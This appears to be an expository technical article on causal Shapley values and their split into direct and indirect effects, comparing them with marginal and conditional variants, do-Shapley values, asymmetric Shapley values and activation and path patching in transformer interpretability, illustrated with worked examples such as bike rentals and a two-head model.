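# Direct and indirect effects in causal Shapley values, compared with mediation analysis and path patching

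## Direct effects, indirect effects and shared credit: the background

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A head can affect the model's answer directly, by adding its own signal to the output, and indirectly, by changing the input to heads in later layers, which changes what they add. To measure how much of an answer comes from one head, a researcher has to separate these two effects. The researcher also has to decide how to divide credit between heads, because a result that starts in an earlier head and reaches the output through a later one depends on both.

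In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is a standard test subject in this field. The head is called L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. L10H7 writes this correction directly to the output, but it also influences L11H10, a head in the next layer. McDougall and colleagues disabled the routes separately and found that most of the head's effect on the model's prediction error went through the direct one. This result doesn't determine how to divide credit for the effect between L10H7 and the earlier components, since L10H7 acts only when they have predicted the repeated word.

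*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for explaining predictions from tabular data, such as bike rentals predicted from season and weather. The method divides a prediction among the input features and splits each feature's share into a direct and an indirect part. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which reverse engineered GPT-2 small, introduced path patching as a way to send a changed signal along chosen routes only.

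### Causal graphs and interventions

Both methods rely on interventions in a causal model. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines such a model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from other variables and from background factors outside the model, together with a probability distribution over those factors. In the causal graph, an arrow runs to each variable from every variable its function uses. For example, in a simple graph for bike rentals, arrows run from season to temperature and from both to the number of rentals.

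The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Variables downstream of X then respond. Under do(season = winter), temperatures fall, and rentals respond to both the season and the temperature. Under do(temperature = 13 °C), rentals respond but the season does not, because no arrow runs from temperature to season. Observing a temperature of 13 °C, unlike setting it, gives information about the season, because a 13-degree day is more likely to fall in October than in July.

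Temperature is a mediator in this graph, meaning a variable through which a cause acts on the output. The direct effect of season is the change in rentals when the season changes and the temperature stays fixed. The indirect effect is the change that passes through temperature. These definitions don't specify whether to fix the temperature at its old value or its new one, and the choice can change the result when the two routes interact.

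### A transformer as a causal graph

A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each one as a vector, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each token position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components communicate through a shared set of vectors called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream by a linear projection and writes to it by adding its output. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers.

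An attention head moves information between positions. One part of it computes an attention pattern, which determines the tokens the head reads from, and another part determines what it copies from them. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a final matrix turn the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

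The additive stream gives every head an arrow to the output, because what a head adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. It also gives every head an arrow to each head in every later layer, so indirect effects are normal in this graph. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so there are no arrows between them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each, or 9,504 head-to-head arrows before counting the MLPs (own calculation).

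Components write to the stream by addition, but their effects on the output need not add up. A head reads the stream to compute both its attention pattern and the information it copies, then multiplies the two. MLPs are also non-linear. Two earlier heads can therefore interact, meaning that together they produce an effect that neither produces alone.

Every function in a transformer's causal graph is known exactly, which makes interventions easier to study than in tabular data such as bike rental records. A researcher can carry out do() on an attention head by overwriting its output and letting the rest of the computation run. With the bike rental data, the researcher has to supply the causal graph from knowledge of the world and then estimate from the records how season affects temperature.

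### Clean and corrupted runs

An intervention needs a value to insert, and in work on language models this value usually comes from a second prompt. Wang and colleagues worked with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a prompt with the same length and grammar, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is "John". The original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. The model's computations on them are called the clean run and the corrupted run.

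Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted their prompts by this swap. Wang and colleagues instead used three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right. The choice determines what an experiment can find, because patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains. Both versions of the sentence about the store call for a name, so patching will not reveal the parts of the model that detect this.

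The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, and the model preferred that name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (own calculation). Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to probabilities because, apart from the effect of the final normalisation, adding a given vector to the stream changes the logit difference by a fixed amount. The same addition can change a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

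Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from the other and measures the change in output. It comes in two directions:

- Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the clean answer returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it.
- Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the clean answer disappears, the activation was necessary to maintain it.

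Both directions are still used. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score language models' answers), offers both with the same interpretation and uses noising by default.

For denoising, Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. This scale can mislead when the names are swapped. If the logit difference is +3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, a patch that merely damages the model, so that it favours neither name, gives a logit difference of 0 and scores 0.5 (own calculation). Heimersheim and Nanda warn of such false positives and advise checking each name's logit separately.

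They also stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose two heads feed a third component that gives the right answer only when both are clean, as in a logical AND. Noising either head destroys the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If one clean head is enough, as in a logical OR, denoising either head restores the answer, while noising only one has no effect because the other is still clean.

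This makes patching scores awkward as a measure of credit. If an AND circuit of two heads adds 1 unit to the output, noising assigns 1 unit to each head and denoising assigns 0 to each (own calculation), so neither set of scores adds up to 1. Ordinary patching also doesn't separate direct from indirect effects, because the patched value reaches everything downstream. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it cannot distinguish a head that works only through a second head from one that also has a direct connection to the output, whereas path patching can, by limiting where the patched value goes.

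### The Shapley value

Game theory has a rule for sharing a joint result among those who produced it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, starts from a value function v(S), which gives the worth of every possible coalition S of players. Let the players arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player's contribution is the amount by which the worth of the coalition rises on that player's arrival, and the Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all orders. For player i among n players,

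φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is what i adds to them.

One of Shapley's own models has a landlord who owns a field and peasants who can work it. With a single peasant and a landlord who does no work, neither produces anything alone, which is the AND circuit again, and each receives half the crop. The case becomes more informative if the landlord can also farm a little. Say that the landlord alone grows 4 units, the peasant alone none, and the two together 10 (own calculation):

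| Order of arrival | Landlord adds | Peasant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord, then peasant | 4 | 6 |
| Peasant, then landlord | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |

The landlord keeps the 4 units produced without help. The remaining 6 are produced only when both players take part, and the rule splits them evenly. For any two players, the rule gives each what it is worth alone plus half of the interaction.

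Heskes and colleagues list four properties that together single out this rule.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all players) minus v(no players).
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.
- Null player: a player that never changes the worth of any coalition receives 0.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition without them receive equal shares.

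Efficiency holds for each order on its own, before any averaging. Players join one at a time, so their contributions sum to the whole difference in value between the empty coalition and the full one. Weighting some orders more heavily than others therefore preserves efficiency, linearity and the null-player property, but not symmetry.

None of these properties fixes the meaning of v. In Shapley's games, v(S) is what coalition S can secure whatever the other players do. When the players are input features or attention heads, v(S) is the model output assigned to S when its members have their actual, clean values, and the analyst has to decide how the absent players get their values. In causal Shapley values, the absent players respond to a do() intervention on the coalition. A different choice generally gives different shares under the same formula.

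### The running example

A model with two heads is enough to compare the methods by hand. Head A comes first and head B later, and B copies A. The output, which can stand for a logit difference, is

y = A + 4B + 2AB.

The causal graph has an arrow from A to B and an arrow from each head to y. In the clean run, A is 1, so B is 1 and the output is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. In the corrupted run, both heads and the output are 0. The numbers are invented for the comparison (own calculation). The methods have to account for the change in output from 0 to 7.

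The term A reaches the output without passing through B, so it belongs to the direct route. The term 4B belongs to the indirect route because it passes through B, but it is less clear which head should get credit for it, since B is active only when A is. The term 2AB could represent an MLP that reads from both heads and responds only when both are active. It requires both A's own signal and B's copy of that signal, so it belongs to neither route alone. The formula for y therefore does not determine how to assign the two units it contributes when splitting the total of 7 into direct and indirect parts.

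## How causal Shapley values are defined

The Shapley formula can divide a prediction among features once every coalition of features has a value. Heskes and colleagues define this value as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Here f is the model, and x is the input whose prediction is being explained, such as the season, temperature and humidity on one day. X is the same features treated as random, varying from day to day as they do in the data. S is the coalition, x_S is the part of x for the features in S, and E is an average. To compute v(S), the analyst sets the features in S to their values in x, lets the remaining features respond, and averages the model's predictions over the values the remaining features then take.

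When S is empty, the analyst sets no features, and v(S) is the average prediction over the data. When S contains every feature, no features are left to average over, and v(S) is the actual prediction f(x). By the efficiency property, the shares add up to f(x) minus the average prediction.

### Three ways to treat absent features

Heskes and colleagues compare their value function with two others. All three average the model's predictions over the absent features, written X_S̄, but they draw these features from different distributions:

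- The marginal version uses P(X_S̄). Absent features keep their unconditional distribution, whatever values the coalition has.
- The conditional version uses P(X_S̄ | X_S = x_S). Absent features follow the distribution found in cases where the coalition's features happened to have their actual values.
- The causal version uses P(X_S̄ | do(X_S = x_S)). Absent features respond only if they are downstream of the coalition.

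Two invented models show how the shares differ (own calculation). In both settings, season affects temperature but temperature does not affect season. A bike rental model uses only temperature and predicts 100 extra rentals for each degree above the yearly mean. The day being explained is 10 degrees above that mean, and 8 degrees above is normal for the season. A hotel model uses only season. For a warm summer day, it predicts 80 more guests than average. If we knew only that the day was warm, the expected prediction would be 60 more guests than average, because a warm day is probably but not certainly in summer.

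| Version | Bike model: season | Bike model: temperature | Hotel model: season | Hotel model: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 0 |
| Conditional | 400 | 600 | 50 | 30 |
| Causal | 400 | 600 | 80 | 0 |

In the bike model, setting the season raises the expected temperature by 8 degrees and the expected prediction by 800 rentals. Season therefore adds 800 rentals if it joins the coalition before temperature and nothing if it joins afterwards, for an average of 400. Its marginal Shapley value is zero because temperature does not respond to season in that version.

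In the hotel model, the conditional version gives temperature credit for 30 guests, although the model ignores temperature and raising a day's temperature would not change its season. Conditional values depend only on how features vary together in the data, so they cannot distinguish a cause from an effect. The causal version gives temperature credit only in the bike model, where the prediction depends on temperature.

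### The dispute over the word "interventional"

Lundberg and Lee used the conditional version to define the values in SHAP, their popular software package for explaining predictions. They then approximated these values with the marginal version, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal version is the right definition.

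In one example, two inputs are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 1/2. Conditional Shapley values split the difference equally, giving 1/4 to each input, because observing either one reveals the other. Marginal Shapley values give the whole 1/2 to the first input, because the model uses only that one.

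Their causal argument distinguishes features in the world from the numbers entered into the model. Typing "winter" into the season field does not lower the number in the temperature field. In their causal graph, an arrow runs from each real feature to its input and from each input to the output, but there are no arrows between inputs. An intervention on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual joint distribution:

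P(X_S̄ | do(X_S = x_S)) = P(X_S̄).

The do-based value function then becomes the marginal one, and the only causal knowledge the analyst needs is that the inputs determine the output. This is why marginal Shapley values are called "interventional". Heskes and colleagues called their own values "causal" to avoid confusion.

Heskes and colleagues treat the features and the model's inputs as the same variables, so do(season = winter) acts on the season itself, which lowers the temperature the model receives. They compare marginal and causal values for two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, when the temperature was about 13 °C and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 bike rentals. The marginal values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature and are nearly the same for the two days. The causal values also give credit to season and differ between the days, since 13 °C is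 cool for October but warm for December.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the marginal version as a special case of the interventional one. Both sides can accept this, because they use the same formula and disagree about which causal graph it should refer to. In practice, they disagree about whether a feature should get credit when the model doesn't use it but it affects one the model does use. In the bike example, Janzing and colleagues would give season a value of 0, and Heskes and colleagues would give it 400.

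Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models. They took each feature's correct share to be its coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, and found that the marginal version came closer to this benchmark than the conditional version. A derivation by Heskes and colleagues shows that for a linear model this benchmark is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the simulations can't determine which definition is right.

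The choice depends on what the explanation is for. Marginal values suit someone debugging a model who wants to know which inputs it uses and how. Conditional values suit someone who wants to know how much a feature's value reveals about the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws this distinction, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two applications that neither version is right in general. Causal values suit someone who wants to know how the prediction would change if a feature changed in the world. For example, an employee considering a degree would want to include the effect of any seniority it might bring.

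*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers want to credit features the model does not respond to, in order to detect indirect influence. Conditional Shapley values credit such a feature whenever it helps to predict other features, whereas causal Shapley values require it to affect them.

Marginal values also require the model to make predictions for combinations of features that never occur, such as a January day at 30 °C, and its output for such a day may be meaningless. Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this problem, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts it. The causal version reduces the problem but does not remove it, because setting the temperature to 30 °C does not restrict the season, so the average still includes some hot January days.

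### From a model's prediction to an outcome in the world

Causal Shapley values explain a model's prediction. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, apply the same formula to an outcome Y that no available model generates. Their example is a video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors contribute to keeping a customer. The value function becomes

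v(S) = E[ Y | do(V_S = v_S) ],

where V_S are the factors in the coalition and v_S their actual values. Jung and colleagues call the resulting shares do-Shapley values. If Y is the output of a model f, then setting every factor gives f(v), and the do-Shapley values are the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues.

The difference between an outcome and a prediction matters when correlations in the data don't reflect causes. Suppose the company gives discounts mainly to customers who are about to leave, and its records don't show who they are. A model trained on the records may predict that customers with discounts are less likely to stay. An explanation of that prediction would give the discount a negative share, even if discounts persuade people to stay. The do-Shapley value of the discount measures its actual effect on retention, so it could be positive.

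Jung and colleagues set out four requirements for a measure of causal contribution, with the average of Y set to 0 for convenience:

- Perfect assignment: the contributions add up to E[Y | do(v)], the expected outcome when every factor is set to its actual value.
- Causal irrelevance: a factor receives 0 if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other factors are also set.
- Causal symmetry: two factors receive equal contributions if setting either one has the same effect on Y, whichever other factors are also set.
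- Causal approximation: for every coalition, the sum of its members' contributions is close to E[Y | do(v_S)]. More exactly, the contributions minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions.

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only measure that meets all four properties. Shapley's uniqueness result takes the value function as given and determines how to divide it. Their result also rules out other value functions. Conditional Shapley values, for example, violate causal irrelevance because they can give credit to a factor with no effect on Y.

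This argument for do() is limited because its requirements already include do(). The approximation requirement compares each coalition's contributions with the result of an intervention on that coalition. Anyone who thinks credit should measure information, as the conditional version does, would reject this requirement and need not accept the conclusion. The theorem does settle the choice for someone who already wants to measure the effects of interventions. The paper, whose co-authors include Janzing and Blöbaum, treats marginal values as correct for a model's prediction when the features do not affect one another.

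### Computing the values from data

To compute causal Shapley values for a prediction, the analyst can run the model on any input but has to estimate how the absent features respond to an intervention. If the causal graph is known and no hidden variable affects two features at once, the joint distribution of the features is a product with one factor for each feature:

P(X) = Π P(X_j | parents of X_j),

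where the parents of a feature are the features with arrows into it. An intervention removes the factors for the features in the coalition, because their values no longer depend on their parents. The other factors stay the same:

P(X_S̄ | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π P(X_j | parents of X_j), with j running over the absent features only.

Any parent in the coalition takes its set value. The analyst can estimate all the factors on the right from ordinary records, without an experiment. In the bike example, the analyst would compute v(S) for season alone by drawing temperatures from past days in that season and averaging the model's predictions over those draws. For temperature alone, the analyst would draw seasons at their usual frequencies and average the predictions in the same way.

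The analyst often knows only part of the causal order. For example, season comes before weather, but it is harder to say whether humidity affects wind speed or the reverse. Heskes and colleagues handle this with a chain graph, in which features the analyst cannot order form a group and arrows run only between groups. The analyst then has to say why the features within each group vary together.

One possible reason is a hidden common cause. Obesity and sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep) might both result from a genetic predisposition. Setting one of them would then leave the other unchanged, so the absent members of a confounded group depend only on earlier groups:

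P(absent members | earlier groups).

The other possibility is that the features affect each other, as when obesity worsens sleep apnoea and sleep apnoea leads to weight gain. Setting one would then change the other, so the absent members also depend on the members that the analyst has set:

P(absent members | earlier groups, set members).

For the bike data, Heskes and colleagues used seven features in three ordered groups: the long-term trend, then two variables for the time of year, then four weather variables. They treated the time-of-year variables as confounded and the weather variables as mutually interacting. They estimated the distributions by assuming that the features jointly follow a normal distribution.

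The description of the groups can greatly change the causal Shapley values. They equal marginal Shapley values if all the features form one confounded group, and conditional Shapley values if all the features form one mutually interacting group. The same data are compatible with both descriptions, so the analyst has to choose between them using knowledge of the subject.

### When the data cannot give an answer

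Hidden common causes are a more serious problem for do-Shapley values, because they can affect the outcome as well as the factors. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the recorded variables are enough to determine it. In the earlier example, the effect of discounts on retention is not identifiable, because the records do not include which customers were about to leave.

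*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the effect of X on Y cannot be determined from any amount of observational data. A hidden variable U with mean 0 determines X, so that X = U. In one model, Y = X − U + noise, and in the other, Y is only noise. Since X always equals U in the observational data, both models produce the same data. But setting X to 5 raises the average of Y to 5 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second.

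A do-Shapley value combines the effects of many interventions, up to one for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions of n factors. Jung and colleagues showed that all of these effects are identifiable if, in the causal graph, no factor is linked by hidden common causes, directly or through a chain of other variables, to anything it directly affects. A computer can check this condition quickly even for large graphs. However, they still needed a separate formula for each coalition and had to estimate the terms in each formula from the data.

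Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, replaced these formulas with a single trained model. An estimand is a formula that expresses a causal effect in terms of observable quantities. In their example, age affects education, and education affects seniority and salary. The estimand for the effect of education on salary is the average salary of people with a given education at each age, averaged over the ages in the whole population. Their method avoids deriving such a formula for every coalition. It has three steps:

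1. Train a causal model with the known graph to reproduce the distribution of the recorded data.
2. Set the factors in a coalition to their actual values in the trained model.
3. Generate samples of the outcome and average them to obtain v(S).

The functions in the trained model may differ from those that produced the data. This doesn't matter for an identifiable effect, because any two models with the same graph and the same distribution of recorded data must give the same value for it. For an effect that is not identifiable, the trained model would still produce a number, but it could be wrong. The method also requires the correct causal graph and a close fit to the data. The amount of computation needed for exact values still grows exponentially with the number of factors.

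Users of this method therefore need to know beforehand whether every coalition's effect is identifiable. Witter and colleagues, in a preprint, prove that checking each factor separately is enough. If any coalition's effect is unidentifiable, the graph contains a structure that also makes at least one single factor's effect unidentifiable. With 20 factors, this means 20 checks instead of up to about a million (own calculation), and the analyst can complete them before training anything. If a check fails, the analyst needs more assumptions or more data. The checks don't test whether the graph is right, and Witter and colleagues leave the effect of errors in the graph to future work.

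### The running example

Identification is not a problem for the two-head model from the background section, y = A + 4B + 2AB, because its causal graph and functions are known. An absent head A keeps its corrupted value of 0, and an absent head B copies whatever value A has. The causal value function for the four coalitions is then (own calculation):

| Coalition set to clean values | A | B | v(S) |
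|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Setting A alone restores the full output of 7 because B responds. Setting B alone gives 4, since A is upstream of B and stays at 0. If A joins first, it adds 7 and B adds nothing. If B joins first, it adds 4 and A adds the remaining 3. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ(A) = (7 + 3) / 2 = 5 and φ(B) = (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.

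The marginal version keeps B at 0 whenever B is absent, so A alone is worth 1. This reverses the shares, giving A 2 and B 5 (own calculation). The conditional version needs data in which some prompts are clean, because B is never 1 in the corrupted run. If a small fraction of the prompts are clean, observing that either head is 1 shows that the other is too, and each head receives close to 3.5 (own calculation).

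Janzing and colleagues' argument for the marginal version does not carry over directly to this case. They could leave out the arrows between features because those arrows belong to the world outside the model, but here the arrow from A to B is part of the model's own computation. B responds to A unless a researcher makes a second intervention to hold B at its corrupted value. The causal share of 5 therefore includes both what A adds to the output directly and what it adds by activating B.

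## How a player's credit is split into direct and indirect parts

Heskes and colleagues split a share, such as head A's 5 units, into a direct and an indirect part within each order of arrival, and then average over the orders.

### The split for one order of arrival

Take one order and one player i. Let S be the players that arrive before i, and L the players that arrive after it. The split uses three average outputs:

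1. Before i arrives: E[ f(x_S, X_i, X_L) | do(X_S = x_S) ]
2. With i's value inserted: E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_L) | do(X_S = x_S) ]
3. After the later players respond: E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_L) | do(X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i) ]

Small letters stand for actual values and capital letters for features that still vary. The first output is v(S) and the third is v(S ∪ {i}), so the difference between them is i's ordinary contribution in this order. In the second output, the model receives i's actual value, but the later players keep the distribution they had before i arrived. The two parts are

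direct part = output 2 − output 1,

indirect part = output 3 − output 2.

They always add up to the whole contribution, because output 2 cancels.

Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from season and temperature, and season is the first feature added when explaining the prediction for a winter day. To find the direct part, the analyst enters "winter" as the season but averages the predictions over temperatures from the whole year. This shows how much lower the model's predictions are in winter at the same temperatures. To find the indirect part, the analyst replaces the year-round temperatures with winter ones and records the further change. The first step changes the season field without changing the season itself, so it uses the separation between model inputs and real features that Janzing and colleagues argued for.

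The direct and indirect parts of a player's Shapley value are the averages of its direct and indirect parts over all orders. A player has no indirect part in an order where everything it affects has already arrived, because none of those things can still change in response.

With marginal Shapley values, the absent players have the same distribution whatever the coalition's values are, so outputs 2 and 3 are equal and the indirect part is zero in every order.

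### The split in the running example

In the two-head model, y = A + 4B + 2AB, head B copies head A, and both start at 0.

If A arrives first, the researcher sets A to 1 while B stays at 0, and the output rises from 0 to 1. B then changes to 1 in response to A, and the output rises from 1 to 7. A's direct part is therefore 1 and its indirect part is 6. B adds nothing when it arrives because it already has its clean value.

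If B arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 4. A stays at 0 because it is upstream of B. When A arrives, the output rises from 4 to 7. B is already fixed at 1, so the whole increase of 3 is direct.

| Order of arrival (own calculation) | A, direct | A, indirect | B, direct | B, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then A | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

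A's direct part is 1 in one order and 3 in the other because the term 2AB adds 2 units only when both heads are active. If A arrives first, those units are added when B responds, so they count as indirect. If B arrives first, they are added as soon as the researcher inserts A, so they count as direct. Mediation analysis calls the 1 the pure direct effect and the 3 the total direct effect, whereas the Shapley value averages them.

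We can also split the credit term by term (own calculation). The term A contributes 1 unit to A's direct part. The term 4B contributes 2 units to A's indirect part and 2 to B. The term 2AB contributes 1 unit to A's direct part and 1 to its indirect part. B gets no credit from 2AB, because setting B alone leaves A, and therefore the term, at 0.

A's direct part is 2 in both the marginal and causal versions, so the 3 units of credit that shift from B to A in the causal version are all indirect (own calculation).

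### Why the mediator takes part of the credit

In the clean run, B is active only because A is, yet B receives 2 units of credit. These come from the order in which B arrives first. In that order, the researcher sets B to its clean value while A is still corrupted, which raises the output. When A arrives later, it can't receive credit for activating B, because B is already active. B's share therefore reflects the effect of setting B by hand, and doesn't mean that B would have become active without A.

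Sijben (2020) works through several small chains of this kind in *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning*, a master's thesis that preceded the paper by Heskes and colleagues. In the simplest one, X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X2 copies X1, and the model returns X2. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. The causal version gives 1/4 to each feature, while the marginal version gives the whole 1/2 to X2. If the model instead returns the average of X1 and X2, the causal shares are 3/8 for X1 and 1/8 for X2. X1's share then splits into a direct part of 1/4 and an indirect part of 1/8 (own calculation).

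Sijben finds the even split in the first chain intuitive because both features provide the same information about the output. But this reason would also support conditional Shapley values, which give the same shares in that chain but can credit features that don't affect the output.

Because a component shares credit with its mediators, its causal Shapley value does not measure its total effect. Suppose each of k components in a chain copies the one before it, and only the last affects the output directly. Setting any one of them to its clean value restores the full output, so each receives 1/k of the credit (own calculation). As the chain grows from two components to ten, the first component's share falls from 1/2 to 1/10, but its total effect stays the same.

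### Four causal structures behind the same data

Heskes and colleagues use a model with two features to show how the shares depend on the causal graph. The model ignores feature 1 and returns f = βx₂. Both features have mean 0, and when feature 1 has the value x₁, the expected value of feature 2 is αx₁. Four different causal structures can produce this same pattern in the data:

- Chain: feature 1 affects feature 2, as season affects temperature.
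- Fork: feature 2 affects feature 1. In the hotel example, feature 2 is the season and feature 1 the temperature.
- Confounder: a hidden cause affects both features.
- Cycle: each feature affects the other.

For the chain, the causal value function is

v(none) = 0, v(1) = αβx₁, v(2) = βx₂, v(1 and 2) = βx₂.

If feature 1 arrives first, it adds αβx₁, all of it indirect because the model ignores feature 1. Feature 2 then adds the remaining βx₂ − αβx₁, all of it direct. If feature 2 arrives first, it adds βx₂ and feature 1 adds nothing. The average over the two orders is

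φ(1) = ½αβx₁ and φ(2) = βx₂ − ½αβx₁.

Only three patterns occur across all four structures and all versions of the Shapley value. The last column shows each pattern for the earlier bike model, in which temperature adds 1,000 rentals, 800 of which we would expect from knowing only the season (own calculation).

| Pattern | Feature 1, indirect | Feature 2, direct | Season and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
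| Direct only | 0 | βx₂ | 0 and 1,000 |
| Evenly split | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ | 400 and 600 |
| Root cause | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ | 800 and 200 |

"Evenly split" means that each feature gets half of the indirect effect αβx₁. How credit is divided depends on the causal structure and on whether the Shapley values are symmetric, averaging over all feature orders, or asymmetric, using only orders in which causes come before their effects.

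| Version | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only |
| Conditional, symmetric | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Conditional, asymmetric | Root cause | Direct only | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Causal, symmetric | Evenly split | Direct only | Direct only | Evenly split |
| Causal, asymmetric | Root cause | Direct only | Direct only | Evenly split |

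The marginal and symmetric conditional versions each give the same answer for all four structures. The asymmetric conditional version is correct for the chain and the fork, but it gives feature 1 credit in the confounder case, where setting feature 1 would not change the prediction. Only the causal versions give feature 1 credit exactly when setting it would change the prediction.

This comparison is an algebraic result for a linear model and, like the uniqueness proof by Jung and colleagues, it assumes that credit should follow interventions. Even under that assumption, it doesn't determine how much credit season should receive in the chain. The two causal versions use the same interventions and graph there, but season receives 400 rentals in one and 800 in the other.

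### Asymmetric Shapley values

The asymmetric version comes from Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They replace the equal weighting of orders with a weight w(π) for each order π:

φ(i) = Σ w(π) × [ v(players up to and including i) − v(players before i) ],

where the weights add up to 1. For explanations in terms of root causes, every order in which known causes come before their effects has the same weight, and all other orders have weight 0. The analyst doesn't need a full causal graph. Knowing that age comes before education, for example, is enough to exclude some orders.

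They argue against symmetry because it requires features that carry the same information to share the credit, even when one completely determines the other and an analyst may want to give all of it to the cause. In the running example, the only admissible order is A and then B. A receives all 7 units, 1 direct and 6 indirect, and B receives none (own calculation).

Frye and colleagues used the conditional value function rather than one based on do(). In a chain this makes no difference, because a cause that has already arrived has the same implications for its effects whether we observe it or set it. Heskes and colleagues prove more generally that the asymmetric conditional and causal values agree if no hidden common cause acts within a group of unordered features.

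In one experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share under the symmetric version but the largest share under the asymmetric one, because it helps predict many of the later features.

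Frye and colleagues also used the reverse order, with effects before causes, to test for discrimination. In their invented college admissions data, gender affected which department applicants chose, and departments differed in how many applicants they admitted. Placing department before gender credits gender only with the influence that doesn't pass through department. Gender's share was zero when no other route existed, and became positive when they added unrecorded referrals that favoured men. The direct effect therefore includes influence through mediators that the data don't record.

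### The effect of a link with zero strength

Asymmetric values can change abruptly when the analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all four input combinations are equally likely, so the average output is 1/2, and the output to be explained is 1. Setting one input leaves the average at 1/2, and setting both raises it to 1. The input set second therefore adds the whole 1/2, and averaging over both orders gives each input 1/4.

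If the analyst draws an arrow of strength zero from the first input to the second, the data and the model stay the same. But the asymmetric version now allows only one order, so its shares change from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2. The symmetric causal shares stay at 1/4 each.

A very weak link that really exists causes almost the same jump. Let the inputs be equal with probability (1 + ε)/2, so that ε measures the strength of the link. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0 and the shares are negative:

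| Version | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric causal | −1/4 | ε/2 − 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | ε/2 − 1/2 |

With ε = 0.01, the symmetric shares are −0.25 and −0.245, and the asymmetric ones are 0 and −0.495 (own calculation). Knowing the correct graph doesn't remove the problem, because the order has its full effect however weak the link is. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in simulations with neural networks trained on 100 data points each.

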